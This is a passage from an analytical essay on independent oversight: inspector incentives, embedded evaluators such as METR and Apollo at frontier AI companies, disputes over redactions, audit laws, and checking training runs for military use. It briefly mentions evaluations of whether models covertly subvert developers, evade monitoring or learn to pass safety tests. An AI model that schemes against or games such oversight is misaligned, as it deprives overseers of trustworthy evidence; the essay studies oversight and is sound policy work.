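Suppose an inspector gains *b* from a false clearance and loses *L* if a repeat inspection exposes it. If a second team rechecks a share *p* of all reports and exposes a false one with probability *d*, she gains on average by lying only when *b* is greater than *p* × *d* × *L*. With Gujarat's 20% recheck rate and a measurement that always reveals the truth, a penalty just over five times the gain would deter her. If the second team could expose only one in ten of the false judgements of purpose it rechecked,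 the penalty would have to exceed fifty times the gain. This calculation applies only to deliberate lies, since a penalty for lying can't deter an inspector who believes her report is true.

Bonuses for accuracy are even riskier. In Gujarat they rewarded agreement with a reliable measurement, but where both teams have to use judgement, a bonus for agreement could reward a shared mistake. At Al Hakam, two teams that made the same mistaken assumption about ventilation would have earned bonuses for clearing the plant.

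One alternative is to test inspectors on cases where the organisers know the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A cooperative laboratory could plant a false purchase record or an undeclared culture before a trial inspection. This would measure how often inspectors notice such things, but not whether they would report a violation by a friendly government.

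Random assignment raises a different problem, because weapons inspectors differ more in skill than the auditors in Gujarat did. In the earlier example of an agency with ten experts among its 100 inspectors, choosing one inspector at random for each visit would cut the detection rate from 70% to 16%. To avoid this, the agency would have to choose only from its experts, who are so few that a state could often guess which one was coming.

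A state can also refuse an inspector assigned to it at random. A Gujarat plant that rejected its auditor risked losing its electricity, but Iran could remove IAEA inspectors without giving a reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars refusals once the OPCW has announced an inspection, so the OPCW could choose the team at random just before the announcement. The state could not then reject the people chosen, though it could still have objected to the best experts when they first appeared on the list.

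Pooled pay is the easiest part of the reform to transfer. The IAEA and OPCW already pay their inspectors from common budgets, though secondment can undermine this. Even honest reports may not change a state's behaviour unless penalties follow. The Gujarat regulator could shut a factory down, whereas the IAEA's Board could only refer Iran to the Security Council.

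## Outside auditors of frontier AI companies

In Gujarat, audits became far more accurate under a reform that stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, still choose theirs. They invite outside organisations, known as evaluators, to test a model or review the company's claims about its safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify a company's claims and compare its practices with agreed standards.

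AI evaluators mostly look for ways a model could cause great harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or working against its own developer. Inspectors of laboratories and enrichment plants instead check whether a civilian project serves a forbidden military purpose. But evaluators face the same difficulty as these inspectors, because the company holds the evidence and has good reasons to keep some of it secret, and few people outside the industry can interpret it.

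### Who audits and who pays

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the most prominent evaluators. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use.

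Other evaluators specialise. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, studies biological risks. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and the company Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it runs. Accenture, a large consultancy, evaluates models through its AI business, Faculty. Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models. Developers still do much of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026.

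Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations typically happen because a company agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. Either way, the company sets the terms. A donor-funded evaluator such as METR avoids the Gujarat auditors' worst problem, since it loses no fee if a company dislikes its report. But it could lose the access it needs to write such reports. A consultancy might lose its fee, its access, and any other work it does for the client.

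### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

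Around the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic described its arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They remain on METR's payroll, much as UNSCOM's seconded inspectors remained on their governments'. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

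| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding customer data protects customers' privacy, but without it an evaluator would struggle to find out whether an army was using a model in a forbidden way.

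OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces many of the terms. Evaluators receive access according to what each assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine four claims:

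- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during use inside the company
- OpenAI's monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR and OpenAI agreed on the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. This gives METR more freedom than a fixed list of tests would, but METR cannot investigate a suspicion in another run without a further agreement.

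Mowshowitz approves of the evaluators but argues that access tailored to each task falls short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The Information, a news outlet, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, though Goodfire may expect another offer.

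Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority. This is a serious weakness, and in one respect Anthropic has more power over METR than Iran has over the IAEA. Iran can refuse individual inspectors, but a treaty obliges it to accept inspection, while no treaty or law obliges Anthropic to admit METR. Expelling METR would break a public promise, and many people would take that as a sign of trouble. This is a deterrent, but its strength depends on how much the public cares at the time.

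### The dispute over publication

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. But a trade secret may also be the best evidence of a risk. For example, a new training method that doubles the speed of research would help a rival, and it also affects how soon dangerous models might arrive.

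On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its own terms, under which it cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

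Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is similar in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a report based on one engineer's mistaken remark, and an attestation gives readers a statement that OpenAI is accountable for. The WHO team in Wuhan, by contrast, relied on what laboratory staff told it. But Apollo's rule makes interviews less useful for uncovering something the company wants to hide. If an employee described a problem that had left no written trace, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined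 and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report what the employee had said.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic before November

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before the embedded team arrived. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. An evaluator who sees both versions can tell whether the redactions would mislead the public.

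In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

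METR published both its original review of Anthropic's report and an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and described how they differed. This let readers see what METR had found before Anthropic fixed the report. If METR had published only the updated review, Anthropic's evidence would have looked better than it was.

In its August report, Anthropic argued that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR reviewed that part of the report in October and agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also took the review as questioning Anthropic's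 methods while agreeing that the risk was low.

The October review also shows how much redactions can matter. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this without publishing the examples.

### The November assessment

The most detailed review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered models that Anthropic had not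 released, including three whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Much of the evidence came from an index that combines many tests, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

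Employees who used the strongest internal model believed, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was far above the measured speed-up, so an auditor who relied on staff opinion would have written a very different report. But the two figures measure different things, since a researcher can finish her own tasks quickly and still have to wait for computing power or other people's decisions.

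The findings appeared on 5 November with a prominent warning about what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that it could not easily describe some of the gaps without revealing the redacted information. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the redactions included METR's analysis of what might slow further acceleration, which matters a great deal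 for any forecast.

METR attaches similar statements to its other reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no important information was missing except where noted. Comparing the statements shows that Anthropic withheld unusually important evidence in November. Without them, readers would not have known how incomplete the report was.

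Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. This is plausible, since a competitor would want a list of the methods that doubled a laboratory's speed. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

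McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The embedded team's terms might produce a fuller report because they limit redactions to narrow categories, whereas the agreement for the November assessment covered anything non-public. The difference in results will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

### What the private version contained

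METR published a second document the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This review also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly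 two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but a reader was unlikely to infer from it that the estimate was so close to the line, or that the company considered it plausible that the line had been crossed. Outsiders could not have learned this from public documents. The comparison required only the right to read both versions and report the difference, with no experiments or special equipment.

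On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic still decided for itself whether it had met the threshold, but by then the public could compare its decision with an outside estimate.

### Friends, colleagues and shared opinions

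METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, adds that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei, but gives no evidence that the connection changed any finding.

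Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose work Kalkar and colleagues cite, fear that an ideological "monoculture" could develop because evaluators and company staff often know the same people and think about the risks of AI in similar ways.

These ties could bias METR's reports in opposite directions. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would tend to make them more favorable, while a shared belief that advanced AI is extremely dangerous would tend to make them more alarming. In the first section's worked example, a bias in an unknown direction made both clearances and adverse findings less informative, so readers cannot correct for it by discounting only one kind of report.

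METR's record does not show whether it is an honest reviewer or a friendly one. In May, October and November 2026 it criticised Anthropic's evidence or wording, but each time it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. An honest reviewer would have written such reports if the models were fairly safe, but a friendly reviewer willing to embarrass the company over details might have written them too. The difference will be easier to see if a model someday poses a serious risk.

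The finding on acceleration is a little more informative because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. It is less clear whether the finding went against Anthropic's interest. It supported Amodei's public warning that AI was progressing too fast. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before.

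Evaluators and developers who share opinions can also share blind spots, like the assumption about ventilation at Al Hakam. If they learned the same methods in the same places, they may trust the same flawed test. Companies could reduce this risk by adding evaluators with different training, such as fraud investigators or safety engineers, who would need help from AI specialists.

### How much assurance an audit gives

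Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, by their account in January 2026. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of risks across the whole company.
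- Level 3 goes further in the same direction. Auditors take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, risks and internal procedures.
- Level 4 requires enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's November assessment seems to have reached parts of Level 2, since it drew on private data and interviews, but it covered only one question and relied on data that Anthropic supplied.

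Weapons inspectors usually need something like Level 4. An auditor who relied on what the host supplied could easily have accepted Iraq's cover story for Al Hakam. An audit at Level 1 or 2 can reveal mistakes, weak reasoning and exaggeration by a basically honest company. Detecting a military project that a company is hiding would require evidence the company cannot easily fake, perhaps from technical checks on training runs.

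Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that even the simpler levels are well founded. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company's training process may have taught the model to pass the tests. Evaluators can confirm that a company ran a test and reported the score correctly, but that does not show that the model is safe.

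Her objection is strongest against a simple pass-or-fail verdict. It applies less to METR's comparison of the private and public reports, which needed no theory of how models behave. Evaluators can also check whether a company followed its own procedures. For the harder questions, Cotra's title suggests publishing the evidence so that others can argue about it. Anthropic's redactions in November prevented much of that.

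### Shares, jobs and who may audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm. They also want a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so have an interest in arguing for more auditing. That argument deserves some suspicion. The proposed waiting periods are more credible because they would restrict the contributors' own careers.

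The AI Evaluator Forum set a stricter rule in AEF-1, its 2025 standard on minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the rule is that people should withdraw from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in it. Anthropic's October statement likewise says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Rules that bar shareholders from audits exclude people who know a lot, because employees of AI companies often receive shares as part of their pay. A former engineer may be the best person to tell whether a company is describing its training process fully. Evaluators that barred every shareholder might have too few qualified people left. A milder rule would bar shareholders from leading an audit and require the rest of the team to disclose their holdings.

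The coin-jar experiments suggest that readers would make poor use of such disclosures. The lead auditor could use them better, for example by keeping a shareholder away from decisions that might move the share price and having someone else check her work. But a team member who reads the training records decides what the lead auditor hears about, so she can influence the result without signing it. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, asking her to sell them before she joins would be simpler. People who hold shares in a private company may be unable to sell, so the milder rule makes more sense for them.

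None of these rules covers friendship or the hope of a future job. Making auditors wait before they can join a company they audited makes such a job less tempting, but it also discourages people from becoming auditors. If a country has only a few dozen people with the right skills, a two-year wait could do more harm by reducing expertise than good by reducing bias.

### A fund that assigns and pays the auditors

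Kalkar and colleagues propose that audited companies should pay for audits without choosing the auditor, as in the Gujarat reform. A law would require AI companies to pay fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would select an evaluator for each audit and pay it from the fund. A separate body would decide which organisations were qualified to be evaluators.

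Evaluators would compete by submitting plans that set out the question, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee would first reject technically inadequate plans and then compare the costs of the rest, so that the cheapest audit would not win automatically. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A company could object to its evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement.

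The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of work, and would pay the same whatever it found. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The Gujarat reform also combined central payment with repeat measurements.

The worked example in the first section gives a rough idea of what random assignment alone could achieve. Suppose half of all evaluators are honest and the other half are friendly, meaning they bury half of their adverse findings. If every company picks a friendly evaluator, 14.3% of cleared companies are violators. If an administrator assigns evaluators at random, the share falls to 11.0%. With only honest evaluators, it would be 7.3%. Random assignment therefore removes a little under half of the extra risk created by friendly evaluators, and removing the rest requires keeping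 them out of the pool.

Under the plan, an arbitrator could order a company that withholds information to hand it over or accept an alternative. If the evaluator still lacked what it needed, it could report that the evidence was insufficient, and the company would not pass. The scale used by the joint team in Wuhan had no option for insufficient evidence.

Kalkar and three colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary bodies do not yet exist. Whoever appoints the administrator would also gain influence over every audit, so a government eager to beat foreign rivals in AI could weaken all the audits at once. All four also have an interest in the plan, since they work for organisations involved in evaluation and want audits to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes, which would create more work for evaluators. Their interest doesn't undermine the case for separating who pays for an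 audit from who chooses the auditor, because the Gujarat evidence supports it independently.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI auditing are new, and few of them oblige a company to have an audit. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American ones:

| Measure | Duty on companies | What evaluators must show | Who checks the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers need an outside audit every year from 2028 | Competence and financial independence from frontier developers | No designating authority specified |
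| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | None | Expertise, independence and documented methods, if they want official designation | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would need an assessment every six months | A federal licence | The Department of Commerce |

Illinois has the only enacted duty in the table, but the law does not specify who decides whether an auditor is independent. If companies may hire and pay their own auditors, "financially independent" could mean little more than owning no shares in the client. Even the Gujarat auditors might have met that test. METR would have a stronger claim to financial independence, although free tokens might call it into question.

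In California, by contrast, a state agency will check evaluators' independence, but no company has to use them. If Illinois accepted only auditors designated by California, each state's law would make up for much of what the other lacks, but Illinois is not required to do this. A separate Californian law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is starting a trial with up to five approved evaluators. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits, which may attract them to the scheme but also gives them a stronger reason to want a lenient evaluator.

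The FRONTIER AI Act would combine a duty with official licensing of evaluators, and CAISI would develop the standards. The Commerce Department could refuse a licence to an evaluator with conflicts of interest, but companies could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would also have CAISI license evaluators, and would protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would stop companies from threatening honest evaluators with expensive lawsuits, but it would also shield careless evaluators from liability.

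Federal law could also replace the state rules before they have much effect. The June draft would override some state laws on AI, and so would a bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers in October, according to Mowshowitz. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A company that will be audited has an interest in a high threshold. All these federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks, so auditors might have no duty to look for forbidden military work.

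The European Union gives its regulator more power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Experts from the Commission's scientific panel must be independent of AI providers. Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for independent outside evaluators to test these models for the most serious risks, with exceptions, for instance when a company searches early but cannot find anyone qualified.

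Companies choose their own evaluators under the European code, and the Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, so the same organisation could both evaluate a company and advise its regulator.

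## Checking AI training runs for military use between rival states

The private evaluators inside AI companies look mainly for catastrophic risks and may never ask whether a model is meant for military use. A rival government would ask this first, and would want an auditor to show whether a company that declared a training run civilian was building something for its country's armed forces, and whether a rule forbade this.

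Inspectors can learn little about a model's purpose from its training run. The run mostly produces general abilities, such as writing code and interpreting images, and customers decide later how to use them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships that put advanced models into military tools: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Records of how many chips ran, and for how long, would look the same with or without such a partnership.

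Missile inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile with an identical first stage. They told the two apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

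### Evidence of military purpose

An auditor would therefore have to rely on circumstances, most of which also have innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What could suggest military work | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Targeting images, sonar recordings, weapons designs | Public text and images contain much military material |
| Later specialised training | Practice at choosing targets or planning attacks | Rescue services also look for vehicles in aerial images |
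| Tests | Scores on war games or weapons questions | Safety testers ask about weapons to check that a model refuses |
| Customers | A contract with a defence ministry | The ministry may want help with payroll |
| Destination of the weights | A copy on a military network | The developer may have published the weights for anyone to download |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose that 20% of sites break the rule, as in the first section's worked example. If 90% of forbidden military projects test a model on weapons questions but 60% of innocent ones do too, finding such a test raises the chance of a violation only to 27%. If half of the forbidden projects leave a copy of unpublished weights on a weapons command's network and only 2% of innocent ones do, finding that copy raises the chance to 86%. The auditor would learn most from places outside the data centre, but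 the data centre's owner may have no power to open them.

### The rules that exist

An inspector would need a rule to apply, and governments have agreed on very few. In November 2024 the United States and China reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military uses of AI.

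Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went somewhat further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which is much broader. The Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

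Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that the US-China agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how compliance would be monitored. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. Even a precise agreement would restrict only how commanders use a model, so a company could train a model entirely for war without violating the agreement.

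American export controls come closer to a rule about training. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to many countries, mainly because of their military uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could begin within about a year, covering where exported chips are, whether the buyers are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. The American export bureau, the exporters or accredited outside auditors could carry out these checks. Exporters have the weakest incentive to report a violation, because they would lose a customer.

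Export controls also give an army a reason to hide work in a civilian data centre. When only civilian companies can buy the best chips, an army gains a lot by disguising its project as civilian work, which it would have little reason to do if it could lawfully train models on its own chips.

Chinese law lets regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. But it gives outside evaluators no continuing role during development, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Chinese officials can therefore see some of the evidence an American inspector would want, but they have no duty to look for military work for that inspector.

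*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes "military limits" among the rules that states might one day adopt. States could restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes, for instance by limiting the use of weapons data in training. Suppose two rivals agreed that a computing cluster declared civilian may not train models on data from weapons programmes or send weights to a military network. Inspectors would then have specific rules to check, and could start by examining how the cluster's computing time was used.

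### Accounting for the chips' time

Each chip can perform a limited number of operations a second, so an inspector can compare what a cluster could have done with what its owner says it did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and that they average 40% of that speed because they wait for data and for each other. The owner declares one training run of 5 × 10^26 operations.

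- The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
- The declared run needs 5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.
- If the cluster ran for 180 days, it performed about 6.2 × 10^26 operations, of which 1.2 × 10^26 are unexplained.

The gap equals 35 days of the whole cluster's work. A secret training run might explain it, but so might failed experiments or work for ordinary customers. The owner could also say that the chips averaged only 32% of their top speed, which would mean the declared run took all 180 days and left no gap.

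To test that explanation, the inspector needs measurements that the owner doesn't control. Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that record the chips' power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. The inspector might detect undeclared work if the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, or if the chips draw more power than it needs or give off physical signals that don't match it. However, researchers still have to work out how to estimate a chip's operations reliably from such signals.

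Even good sensors would miss most military specialisation, because it needs so little computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight in the model for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. Training a finished trillion-weight model on 10 billion tokens of military material would therefore take 6 × 10^22 operations, which the cluster could do in 25 minutes. A 1% error in accounting for the cluster's use over 180 days could hide 43 hours of computing, enough for about 100 such sessions.

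A smaller cluster of 1,000 chips could do the same job in less than two days. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. Compute accounting could therefore help show that nobody secretly trained a second frontier model, but not that nobody adapted the declared model for military use.

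### Recomputing random parts of a run

An inspector can also check whether the owner described the declared run truthfully. During training, the owner regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, which divides the run into segments. The inspector takes the copy from the start of a segment, repeats that segment with the declared data and code, and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two should match closely, but may not match exactly because small rounding differences build up.

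The inspector doesn't have to repeat the whole training run. If the owner misdeclared 2% of the segments and she repeats 100 segments chosen at random, she has an 87% chance of catching at least one false one (1 − 0.98^100).

The figure depends on several conditions:

- **The owner must not be able to predict her choice.** If it knows which segments she will check before it hands over the records, it can make sure those are accurate, and the chance of catching it falls to zero.
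- **Recomputation must expose a false segment when she picks one.** Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might construct data and code that reproduce a result it never computed that way. If this works half of the time, her chance falls to 63%.
- **The false share must not be tiny.** If the owner misdeclared only 0.1% of the segments, she would have a 10% chance of catching one and would need to check about 2,000 to get back to 87%.

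The two sides can make an unpredictable choice of which training segments to check without trusting each other. The owner first gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of every segment's record, which commits the owner to the contents without revealing them. Each side then seals a secret number. Once both numbers are sealed, the two sides open them and use the sum to choose the segments. If either number is random, neither side can steer the result.

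Recomputation also takes a lot of equipment. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments, repeating 100 of them means redoing 1% of its operations, which would take a separate cluster of 1,000 similar chips 145 days. With 100,000 segments, repeating 100 would take about two weeks, and the 87% would stay the same.

A perfect match still wouldn't show that the run was civilian. If the owner labelled drone footage as industrial images and trained on it, the inspector would get the declared result every time. Somebody has to look at the images and judge what they are for.

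### Where the inspector needs trust

Technology can replace trust in some steps of an inspection more easily than in others.

| Step | How the inspector could fail or cheat | What protects the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading sensors | She miscounts, or records details of the site for her government | Both sides can read the same sealed sensors, and escorts can limit what she sees |
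| Choosing segments | She tells the owner her choice in advance | Neither side can predict a joint draw |
| Recomputing them | She copies the model or misreports a mismatch | The owner controls what leaves the room, and another inspector can repeat the work |
| Judging the data and tests | She overlooks military material, or sees weapons in civilian data | A mixed team can publish its disagreements |
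| Tracing customers and weights | She repeats what an intelligence service tells her | Very little if the sources stay secret |

The mathematics protects both sides best in the first few steps, which provide the least evidence of military purpose. The last two steps could establish whether a training run has a military purpose, but they depend on the same kind of judgement that divided inspectors at Iraq's Al Hakam plant. Even with better chips and sensors, the two sides would therefore still have to decide who inspects.

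### Who would inspect

Baker and colleagues leave this open. Their working paper for RAND, an American research institute, concentrates on how a verifier could check four things: that declarations about a cluster's work are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strong evidence on three does not make up for weak evidence on the fourth.

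They describe six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors outside the chips, combined with recomputation
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The verifier could be a government or a third party. Baker and colleagues think an inspected state may more easily trust a third party not to steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But they also think a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. That might calm fears of spying, but the office would still choose the interviewers and control what happened to their notes.

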